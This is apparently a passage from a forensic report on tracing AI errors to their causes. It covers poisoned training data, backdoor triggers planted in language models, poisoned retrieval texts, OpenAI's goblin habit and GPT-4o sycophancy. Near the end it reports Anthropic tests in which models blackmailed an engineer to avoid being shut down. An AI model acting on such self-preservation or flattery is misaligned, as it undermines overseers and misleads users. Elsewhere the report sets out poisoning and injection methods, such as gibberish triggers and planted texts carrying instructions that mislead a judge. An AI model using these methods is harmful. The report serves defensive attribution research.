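| Attack | One malicious owner | Four malicious owners |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% (100%) | 95.5% (100%) |
| Subpopulation, which mislabels a group of similar images | 72.2% (92.1%) | 24.0% (1.6%) |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% (25.0%) | 0% (0%) |
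| Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack with a trigger | 35.3% (79.4%) | 0.2% (9.4%) |

UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of innocent owners, while unlearning flagged up to 2.5% in the BadNets tests. But UTrace often missed owners who used clean-label attacks. When four owners used Witches' Brew, a malicious owner scored highest in every test, yet no score was high enough for UTrace to flag anyone.

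In federated learning, each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting updates to a central server, which combines them. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) developed FLForensics, a method for finding the clients behind an attack. The server saves the model and the clients' updates at regular intervals. After the model mislabels an attack input, the server estimates how much each client's updates reduced the loss on that input paired with the wrong label.

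Judging clients by this score alone can implicate honest ones. Suppose an attacker wants the model to label certain cars as birds. An honest client with unusually many bird photos makes the model more likely to answer "bird" for any image, including the attacker's cars. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score using a random image labelled "bird". The honest client scores highly on both, while the attacker scores highly mainly on the attack input.

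Jia and colleagues tested the method on five datasets and three attacks, usually with 20 malicious clients among 100. It classified at least 95% of clients correctly in every combination and wrongly flagged at most three honest clients. Without the second score, it flagged nine or ten of the 80 honest clients in the CIFAR-10 tests. Poison Forensics, which the researchers adapted to the same task, flagged 10 to 18.

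Retraining one model without the clients that FLForensics had flagged cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and slightly raised the model's accuracy on ordinary images. This is a true ablation, so it is much better evidence of cause than a similarity score, which depends on approximations. A developer who has narrowed the suspects to one group may be able to do the single retraining it requires.

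### Ordinary errors

All these methods were designed for poisoned models, but an investigator with a single wrong answer doesn't know whether the model was poisoned. Shan and colleagues expected ordinary errors to be fragile, meaning that unlearning any large part of the training data would change them. If so, investigators can't clear either group in the first round, and they conclude that poisoning was not the cause. The researchers tested this on 100 ordinary errors from each of the five datasets, and on 2,000 inputs that an attacker had altered without touching the training data. The method correctly ruled out poisoning every time.

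Jia and colleagues tested a similar check on 50 errors caused by attacks and 50 ordinary errors. It correctly identified 96% of the attack errors and 98% of the ordinary ones. But if attacks cause only 1% of a model's errors, about two thirds of the errors it blames on attacks would be ordinary. The 98% is also a rough estimate, because the check misclassified just one of the 50 ordinary errors.

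UTrace flags an owner only if the owner's score passes a threshold, which Rose and colleagues set using ordinary errors. They trained models on clean data and chose a threshold that would give a false positive rate of 0.1% for those models' errors. An investigator who looked only at the ranking could blame an innocent owner, since some owner has the highest score after every error, including ordinary ones.

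FLForensics can also give misleading results when an attack has failed. In one test, 20 malicious clients used a two-by-two-pixel trigger that almost never worked. FLForensics cleared all 20 and flagged ten honest clients. Jia and colleagues point out that the method works once an attack is effective, but an investigator would first have to establish that there was such an attack.

Uneven data can also lead tracing methods to flag ordinary examples. Jia and colleagues poisoned 10% of a dataset in which some labels were much more common than others, and chose a common label as the attacker's target. Poison Forensics found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. Because there were nine times as many clean images as poisoned ones, only about 37% of the flagged images were poisoned. FLForensics, which they adapted to work on single examples, wrongly flagged 0.8% of the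 clean images.

### Honest mislabelling

None of these tests included training data mislabelled by mistake, but we can work out what would happen in some cases. In one of the attacks on FLForensics, malicious clients labelled photos of unripe bananas as cucumbers. The method found seven of the eight clients responsible and wrongly flagged one of the 32 honest ones. A client who mistook green bananas for cucumbers could have supplied the same photos and labels. The client's software would then have sent the same updates, and FLForensics would have given them the same scores.

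The formal definition of poisoning that Jia and colleagues use doesn't separate these clients either. In words, it describes malicious clients as aiming to make the model give the wrong label. In mathematics, it compares the effects of two updates:

- On the attack input, paired with the wrong label, the malicious client's update leaves the loss no higher than an honest client's update would.
- On an ordinary input that really has that label, the malicious client's update leaves the loss no lower than an honest client's would.

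The researchers prove that, under this definition and if the loss changes linearly for small updates, the difference between the two scores separates malicious clients from honest ones. They sum the two inequalities over the saved training rounds. The proof doesn't depend on the client's intent, so it applies equally to a careless client whose updates satisfy the same inequalities.

The same argument applies to Poison Forensics and UTrace. If a labelling company's staff misread their instructions and label every stop sign that has a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, they could produce the same dataset as an attacker. A method that uses only the data, the model and the error must then give the same result in both cases. Its likelihood ratio for an attack versus this mistake is exactly 1, however high its precision was in tests where every planted error came from an attacker.

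Traceback can identify the wrong party. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could construct an error that leads investigators to blame an innocent data supplier. They recommend that a person confirm any result before anyone acts on it, and that developers keep reliable records of where their training data came from. Rose and colleagues assume that whoever reports an error is honest, but note that a malicious user could report one to incriminate a data owner.

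Traceback still helps investigators work out where to look for intent. Once they know which examples caused an error, they can check who supplied them and whether the same supplier made similar mistakes elsewhere. A careless labeller would probably confuse some ordinary signs too, while an attacker has a reason to mislabel only those with the trigger. The images themselves can also be evidence of intent. In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct, but many images contain tiny changes that are calculated to affect one particular answer and are very unlikely to occur by accident.

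The mislabelled bananas have no such marks. To decide whether the client meant to damage the model, investigators would need evidence such as the labelling instructions, messages between the people involved, or signs that someone knew about the error and tried to exploit it. If the instructions showed a green banana as an example of a cucumber, an honest mistake would be the better explanation, although someone might have written them that way on purpose.

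## A few planted documents in a language model

In October 2025, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute planted a simple behaviour in language models of up to 13 billion parameters with only 250 documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly matters. If poisoning always needed a fixed share, it would become harder as language models grew. In the yellow-square attack on CIFAR-10, the attacker controlled one training image in ten. To control one page in ten of a single monthly Common Crawl release, an attacker would have to publish about 200 million web pages.

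### The experiment with 72 models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb. The largest model therefore learned from 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's text at random. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

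The planted documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, so it is far higher for gibberish than for normal writing. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

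With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many planted documents the model had been trained on. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, it took 50 to 90 planted examples to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

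### Why volume is a poor guide

An investigator therefore can't judge the effect of suspect text by its volume. The 40,000 Pravda articles that DFRLab found in Common Crawl may not have influenced any model, while an attacker could plant a trigger with far fewer documents.

The trigger was very rare in ordinary text, so almost no other document affected what the model learned to produce after it. By contrast, 250 articles making a false claim about the war in Ukraine would be far outnumbered by accurate reports, so the result doesn't mean that they could change a model's answers about the war. An obscure subject like Harnley's water supply is closer to the experiment, but the comparison is still loose, because the researchers planted a habit that depends on a trigger and didn't try to plant a false belief.

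A set this small is also very hard to find by reading. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and OLMo 2 32B was trained on 3.2 billion documents (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). If 250 of them were planted, someone who read 10,000 random documents would have less than a 0.1% chance of seeing even one. They would have to read about 38 million to have a 95% chance.

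But investigators may not need to find the whole set. Since 100 documents failed to plant the behaviour, a developer who removed 150 of the 250 and retrained the model might well get rid of it. The researchers didn't test any number between 100 and 250, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

### What the experiment left out

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish habit survives the realistic fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. They ran a simpler test on the models that switched to German, training them further on German questions with English answers. This cut Pythia's switching rate to almost zero, and 100 such examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to below 30%. The test favours the defender, because the examples were the exact opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the behaviour would have no reason to write them.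 Earlier studies cited in the paper give mixed results. In one, triggers for gibberish survived fine-tuning, but triggers for answering harmful requests mostly did not.

More pretraining on clean text also weakened the switching behaviour, though slowly. If a developer has trained a model further since an incident, investigators may fail to reproduce the behaviour even if planted text caused it. They need to test the version that was running at the time.

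The team also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the crawler and the developer's filters. Llama 3.1 405B, which DFRLab tested for memorised articles, has about 30 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment.

### Searching for the model's own words

Liu and colleagues built a tool, also called OLMoTrace, that compares an OLMo model's answer with everything the model was trained on. It works in four steps:

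1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording overlaps with the user's prompt and the whole answer.

Reading 4.6 trillion tokens for each answer would take too long, so the developers sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. The program can then look up a phrase as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. For answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of storage. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top-ranked documents at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

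OLMoTrace's speed makes it a good first step, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool returned documents with the same words. The model could have learned the fact from any of them, or from many others that phrase it differently.

Matching also fails when a model learns a behaviour without copying any text. In the 250-document experiment, a poisoned model makes up new gibberish each time, so its output wouldn't match the planted documents beyond a few short fragments. When a model switches to German, it answers in its own words. For both behaviours, an investigator would do better to search the training data for unusual phrases from the user's prompt, because the prompt contains the trigger. This works only if someone saved the exact prompt.

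Searching the training data for the prompt or the response can find nothing even when someone planted the behaviour. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bouaziz and others, who used optimised training text to teach a model responses to particular prompts without including either the prompts or the responses in the training data.

Small changes in wording can also make exact matching fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source highly. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other files also contained.

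### Influence estimates for language models

Influence functions don't need matching words, because they estimate how a training example changed the model. But Liu and colleagues consider them intractable for trillions of tokens. Getting a document's gradient requires running the model on that document, so covering the whole training set takes roughly as much computing as training on it once. The gradients are also hard to store, because one gradient for a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

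*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to reduce the computing resources needed to estimate influence, including compressing the gradients and approximating the Hessian. An investigator could also use a text search to choose a few thousand candidates and estimate influence only for those, but this would miss any planted document that the search didn't find.

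The accuracy of these estimates is hard to test because researchers rarely know which documents a model learned a fact from. In an early solution, described in *TRAK* (2023), researchers fine-tune a model on short texts and pick out the facts that it gets right only afterwards. An attribution method should then return the texts that state each fact. But the model may already have learned part of a fact in pretraining. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, published in October 2026, avoids this problem by using only invented facts, which the model can only have learned from documents the researchers wrote.

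*Under the Influence* (2026), the first systematic test of influence functions on pretraining data, appeared a month later. The documents that the methods ranked as most influential were relevant on average, but did not always have the property under investigation. A document can rank highly because it shares some other feature with the question. For the false warning about Harnley, such a method might return articles about chemical spills elsewhere, or advice on moving to a small town. The results also varied with model size, method and the kind of behaviour.

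Planted text can be hard to detect even in a document the method examines. Gradient methods usually score a document by averaging over all its tokens, so a planted sentence of 20 tokens in a page of 2,000 makes up only 1% of the average.

Different methods can also disagree, which matters when the result is evidence in a dispute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim and leave out negative results from other methods. The parties could guard against this by agreeing on the methods before anyone runs them and by reporting every result.

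### Signs of a planted set

Suppose a search turns up 250 documents that probably caused the behaviour. Investigators then have to work out whether someone planted them. The table lists signs they might look for, innocent explanations for those signs, and ways an attacker could avoid leaving them.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How an attacker could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The same rare phrase in documents on unrelated subjects | A website template or a software error | Use a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger |
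| Garbled text, or instructions that don't belong | Bad scans or machine translation | Write fluent documents |
| The same website, author or week of publication | One publisher, or one import of old files | Spread the documents out, or edit pages on a trusted site |

A shared rare phrase is probably the best of these signs for the attack that Souly and colleagues tested. But they cite research on other triggers, including punctuation, a grammatical pattern, a writing style or the mention of a recent event, and a search for a repeated phrase would miss all of these. A less distinctive trigger is riskier for the attacker, because ordinary users are more likely to set it off by accident and report the result.

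Garbled text is a weaker sign. *MIRAGE* (2025), a study of attacks on retrieval, asked a language model to rank documents by how likely they were to be poisoned. Its list of signs included broken grammar, contradictions, odd formatting and robotic sentences. Many legitimate web pages have these features, and so do the Pravda network's machine translations. Careful attackers can avoid them. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records which studies required planted data to pass human inspection.

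A common origin can be strong evidence, as it was for the sites that VIGINUM linked to TigerWeb. But an attacker might edit pages on a site that thousands of honest people also edit. Investigators couldn't identify the attacker's text from the site's name and would need the edit history. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

An accident could also produce all three signs. A faulty scanning program might stamp the same strange error code on 250 old reports, each time just before a page of unreadable characters. A model trained on them could learn to write gibberish after the code. The documents would share a rare phrase, garbled text and an origin, and the model would behave as if someone had attacked it. The reports' history would be better evidence than their contents. If the scans dated from 2009, for example, it would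 be very unlikely that anyone had made them to influence a language model.

### Tracing an answer to retrieved text

The search is much easier when the text reached the model through retrieval. In a typical test system, software searches several million texts for the five most similar to the user's question, and the model reads only those five. If the operator keeps a log of them, investigators have to check five texts instead of 3.2 billion.

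Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced a tool called RAGForensics for this kind of search. Suppose a user reports that a chatbot named Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. RAGForensics does the following:

1. It retrieves the five texts in the database that are most similar to the user's question.
2. It shows each text to a language model and asks whether the text tries to produce the answer "Tim Cook", whether or not that answer is correct.
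3. It removes the texts for which the model says yes and retrieves new ones to replace them.
4. It repeats this until it has found five texts for which the model says no.

The researchers tested three attacks on three databases, usually with five planted texts per question. RAGForensics classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the ordinary texts and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. When the researchers added false statements to the planted texts to mislead the tool, it still classified at least 97.3% of texts correctly.

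Largely the same team later found attacks that did get past RAGForensics. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Phantom, an attack that makes a chatbot refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed 79% of the planted texts in one database and 87% in another, because instructions inside the texts misled the language model judging them.

Their new tool, RAGOrigin, relies more on measurements. It feeds texts to the chatbot in groups of five, starting with those most similar to the question, and checks which groups reproduce the wrong answer. It stops when half the groups have failed to reproduce it. Each text then gets a score that combines how similar it is to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording, and how probable it makes the wrong answer. A clustering program separates the high-scoring texts from the low-scoring ones, and RAGOrigin identifies the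 high-scoring texts as the cause of the wrong answer.

In the main tests, this method wrongly flagged at most 3% of ordinary texts and missed almost none of the planted ones. It took about two seconds per incident on a server with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in language model fees.

Both tools need someone to report the wrong answer first. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, a tool that looks for planted answers without such a report. It detected them better than RAGForensics and took less time per question.

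### Texts that work together

Investigators could also remove each retrieved text in turn and see whether the answer changes. This fails if several texts are each enough to cause the answer, as with the two sources of the Harnley warning. Giving the model one text at a time avoids that problem but misses answers that depend on several texts together. For example, if one text says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone would lead the model to answer that Alice is taller than Charlie.

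*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by estimating each text's Shapley value over combinations of the others. To reduce the number of combinations, it starts by scoring texts in groups. Given 50 texts, it divides them into eight groups of six or seven and calculates how much each group raises the probability of the answer. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and scores the halves. After a few rounds, five single texts remain.

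The researchers prove that TracLLM finds every responsible text when any one of them is enough to produce the answer, or when all of them are necessary. In both cases, a group has a positive Shapley value if it contains a responsible text and a value of zero if it doesn't. If there are no more than five responsible texts, their groups are therefore always among the five that TracLLM keeps. The proof assumes exact Shapley values, but TracLLM estimates them from a sample of combinations.

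The table compares four methods on three databases. In each test, the model read 50 texts, and the researchers had planted five in the database. Each method had to name five suspects.

| Method | Precision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each text in turn | 24–34% | 19–33 seconds |
| Ask the model which texts it used | 61–74% | Under 1 second |
| Give the model one text at a time | 75–87% | About 2 seconds |
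| TracLLM | 78–89% | 96–144 seconds |

TracLLM was only slightly better at finding planted texts than giving the model one text at a time, and it took at least about 50 times as long. The extra time is worthwhile when planted texts depend on each other. In a test with GPT-4o mini where two planted texts worked together, TracLLM found 91% of them and the simpler method found 36%.

Asking the model which texts it used is risky even with a stronger model. GPT-4o's precision on one database fell from 88% to 50% when the planted texts included an instruction not to cite them. *AttnTrace* (2025) instead measures how much attention the model gave to each text, and reports better results than earlier methods.

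TracLLM always returns as many texts as the investigator requests. When the researchers planted one text and requested five, the results included the planted text 92% of the time, but at least four of the five texts were always ones the researchers hadn't planted. Investigators should therefore confirm the result by removing the returned texts and checking whether the attack still works. In one database with three planted texts per question, removing them cut the attack's success rate from 50% to 7%. The same wrong answers appeared 5% of the time without any attack.

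The text responsible for a model's misbehavior may also contain only a few planted words. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) argues that scoring whole documents is therefore too coarse, and traces answers to individual phrases. An investigator who knows the phrase can check who added it to the text and when.

### Planted text or honest mistake

An honest mistake in a retrieved document poses the same problem as honest mislabelling in training data. RAGForensics would probably flag the document as poisoned, because the tool checks only whether a text leads to the answer.

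To recognise errors that come from the model's own training, Zhang, Liu and colleagues remove the flagged texts and ask the question again. If the wrong answer comes back, they conclude that no attack caused it. This test can distinguish a bad document from a false belief inside the model, but it can also miss a real attack. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues removed the texts that RAGForensics had flagged in one of the Phantom tests, the attack still caused refusals 90% of the time. Anyone applying the rule would have attributed all those refusals to the model.

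Wang, Zou and colleagues tried TracLLM on a well-known error. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews told a user to add glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The researchers collected 303 comments from the Reddit discussion behind the answer and used Llama 3.1 8B in place of Google's model. TracLLM correctly picked out a joke recommending Elmer's school glue. Its author was joking with other Reddit users, so the comment belonged to the background corpus, but TracLLM would also have picked it out if someone had written it to fool Google.

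RAGOrigin's scores have the same limitation. They are high for texts that closely match the user's question and make the wrong answer more probable. Attackers write such texts on purpose, but a worried resident of Harnley who believed the joke might also write one without meaning to mislead anyone, such as a page called "Is the tap water in Harnley safe?"

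## OpenAI's goblins: tracing a habit to the developer's own training

In late 2025, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins in answers that had nothing to do with them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward, a score the company used in training to make some of the model's answers more playful. The habit was mostly harmless. OpenAI described its investigation step by step.

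### From a word count to a personality setting

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so we can't tell how often an ordinary user saw either word.

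The words became even more common with GPT-5.4. This time, the company compared ChatGPT's user-selectable personalities, each of which adds its own system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

The Nerdy setting's 66.7% share of goblin mentions is about 27 times its 2.5% share of responses. Its rate of goblin mentions is about 78 times the rate in the other settings combined. For example, if 100,000 ChatGPT responses contained 300 goblin mentions, the 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 200, or 8 per 100 responses, and the other 97,500 would contain 100, or about 0.1 per 100.

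OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. If people online had started writing more about goblins, we would expect a model trained on their text to use the word more in every setting. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports figures from OpenAI's chart that support this. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy setting, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional.

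A trend could still have had an effect through the prompt. If goblins had become popular mainly among programmers and fantasy fans, a prompt asking for a nerdy style might bring out those groups' vocabulary. But if the prompt's wording was the same for both versions, the prompt alone can't explain the roughly 40-fold rise under Nerdy.

### Pranksters would cluster too

Suppose that 100 members of a forum decide to make ChatGPT talk about goblins. They choose Nerdy because it goes along with their requests, and each gets it to mention goblins twice. In the example above, they would account for all 200 of the Nerdy mentions. Two thirds of the goblin mentions would again come from 2.5% of the responses, but the cause would be coordinated manipulation, not a fault in training. Another possible explanation is that users who chose Nerdy ask more questions about fantasy games.

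OpenAI could check for pranksters by counting how many accounts the mentions came from and how often the user had mentioned goblins first. It could also run ordinary questions, such as ones about spreadsheets, with and without the Nerdy prompt. If goblins appeared only with the prompt, the users' choice of questions could not be the reason. OpenAI reports neither check, but its next step avoided the problem by using answers from training instead of conversations with users.

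### Comparing the rewards

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This is stronger evidence than the clustering. Both kinds of output were responses to the same task, so differences between users' questions can't explain the gap in scores. The comparison also identifies a mechanism, because training on this reward would make creature words more common.

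OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it checked or how large the difference in scores was. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for creatures in 16 of them. If the reward didn't favor or penalize creatures, so that each dataset was like a coin toss, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would happen about 1.3% of the time. A company that checks dozens of rewards will find some results like this by chance, but coincidence is less likely here because the clustering had already led OpenAI to suspect its personality training.

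The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the word itself. Engineers could test this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same output and scoring it again. The model would pick up the word in either case, but if the reward favours any whimsical image, a repair that targets only goblins could lead the model to use another creature instead. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

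The comparison also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. A developer can build a reward by training a second model on people's ratings, and an organised group of raters could train that model to score goblins highly. OpenAI says what the reward was for but not how it was built. The comparison makes the prank much less likely, but ruling it out would require knowing how OpenAI built the reward.

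### How the habit left the Nerdy setting

A third of the goblin mentions appeared without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. So the company measured how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins at different points in training, both with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

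Something else that affected every setting at once could also have caused this parallel rise. To test that, engineers could train a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it made both changes, fewer goblin mentions in a later model would not be enough to tell which one had worked.

A controlled experiment shows that this kind of transfer can happen. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that always contained the word "goblin". They trained each model under one system prompt and tested it under others. Models trained with "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under many other prompts. Models trained with some more unusual prompts mostly mentioned goblins only under the prompt used in training. The researchers taught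 the habit through examples rather than rewards, so the results don't show how far OpenAI's reward would have spread it.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have spread it further:

1. The reward gives playful answers high scores.
2. Some of those answers contain goblins.
3. The model writes about goblins more often in training.
4. Developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning.
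5. The model learns from these examples to mention goblins even more.

Zhao and colleagues tested something similar to the reuse in step 4. When they trained a model on goblin answers only under a particular prompt, it mentioned goblins an average of 63.5 percentage points more often with that prompt than with others. When they had first trained it on goblin answers without a system prompt, the gap was only 4.8 points. We would expect the gap to shrink like this if Nerdy answers ended up among the examples for ordinary conversations.

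The loop makes the origin of the habit harder to find. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". An investigator who began with GPT-5.5 might think someone had planted them, since they share an unusual word. If an earlier model wrote them, the investigator would need to know which version it was, what prompt it had and which reward scored its answers. Without that information, the investigator couldn't tell whether the earlier model wrote them because of its training or because pranksters got it to.

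OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The drop is weak evidence about the cause, because total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if former Nerdy users had received answers with the same goblin rate as everyone else, regardless of why Nerdy's rate was higher.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 started training before the company found the cause. The increase could therefore have come from the old reward, the reused answers or both. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the full instruction.

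### Ten answers are too few

People on social media speculated about that instruction before OpenAI explained it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post, collects several of their guesses. In one, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a couple of human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had overemphasised their feedback. He was right to suspect the feedback used in training, although OpenAI blames a reward for a personality and doesn't mention such raters.

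The post's author asked several GPT models each question ten times. GPT-5.5 never named a goblin when asked for a creature beginning with G, a favourite word or a topic for a conversation about fantasy. GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" as its favourite word in eight of ten answers. The author took the results as evidence against the goblin habit being an artefact of training on human feedback, but OpenAI's account soon contradicted that conclusion.

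As with Grok's rare toxic replies, a small test can miss a rare habit. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a sample of ten answers will contain no goblins about 90% of the time. Asking for a single word also leaves no room for a metaphor. A better test would collect thousands of longer answers under each personality, but even then only OpenAI could see the rewards.

### Flattery and organised voting

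Organised voting was more plausible in the GPT-4o sycophancy episode of spring 2025, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

Votes can change what a model claims as well as its tone. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user could teach a model false claims using only prompts and votes. They worked mainly with a 7-billion-parameter model and training sets of about 2,000 votes, and a few hundred malicious votes were enough.

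ChatGPT is much larger, with 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But perhaps few of them rate its responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which describes training on reactions to Meta's chatbot, reports that only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a "love" reaction. At that rate, a million messages would produce about 1,000 reactions, and if an organised group added 200 more, those would make up a sixth of the total. The researchers kept adversarial examples in the data from Meta's chatbot.

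Changing a model's manner on every subject should still be harder than planting a claim about one obscure subject, because an organised group's votes have to compete with everyone else's. Suppose users cast 500,000 votes on flattering answers and 80% are positive. The group would need to add about 56,000 positive votes to raise that share to 82%.

OpenAI's A/B test is the best public evidence that no organised group was necessary. Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI says the test seemed to show that these users liked the new version. If it chose them at random, members of an organised group would have been a tiny minority unless the group was enormous. Ordinary users' tastes are therefore enough to explain why the thumbs signal might reward flattery. But these users could have liked something else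 about the update, which also changed the model's memory and added fresher data.

The voting records would provide a more direct test. Researchers have studied organised voting on Chatbot Arena, a website that publicly ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) looks for users who repeatedly cast the same vote or otherwise vote abnormally, but notes that spreading votes over several accounts makes the rigging harder to detect. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Chatbot Arena knew of no real attempts at manipulation at the time.

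If accounts had organised to vote for flattery, OpenAI's records might show a cluster of them approving it in unrelated conversations at similar times. Methods for finding coordination networks could detect such a cluster. Ordinary approval would come from a very large number of unconnected accounts. OpenAI hasn't published an analysis that looks for this pattern, and there is no public evidence of a campaign.

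Engineers could also repeat the training without the thumbs votes, and then with only the votes from a random sample of long-standing accounts. If the model still flattered people without the votes, the votes were not needed to cause the flattery. If it flattered people only when trained on votes, and the random sample's votes were enough, ordinary users could have caused the problem by themselves. OpenAI did not report such a test.

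It also lacked a measurement from before the update. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and its other tests looked good, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that the company's leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The update came out in late April, so it can't have caused those conversations. A test of the March version would show how much of the flattery was already there.

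### Blackmail in tests and stories about hostile AI

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which AI models, acting as agents in fictional companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The company had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use when it published the tests (Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*).

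Anthropic later blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post that Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes. Novelists and film critics wrote most such text for people, so it would belong to the background corpus. In the longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give Anthropic's own training a larger role. They considered three explanations:

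- Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded blackmail.
- Claude had generalised badly from other training, such as training for technical skills.
- Safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar role as an agent Claude fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining.

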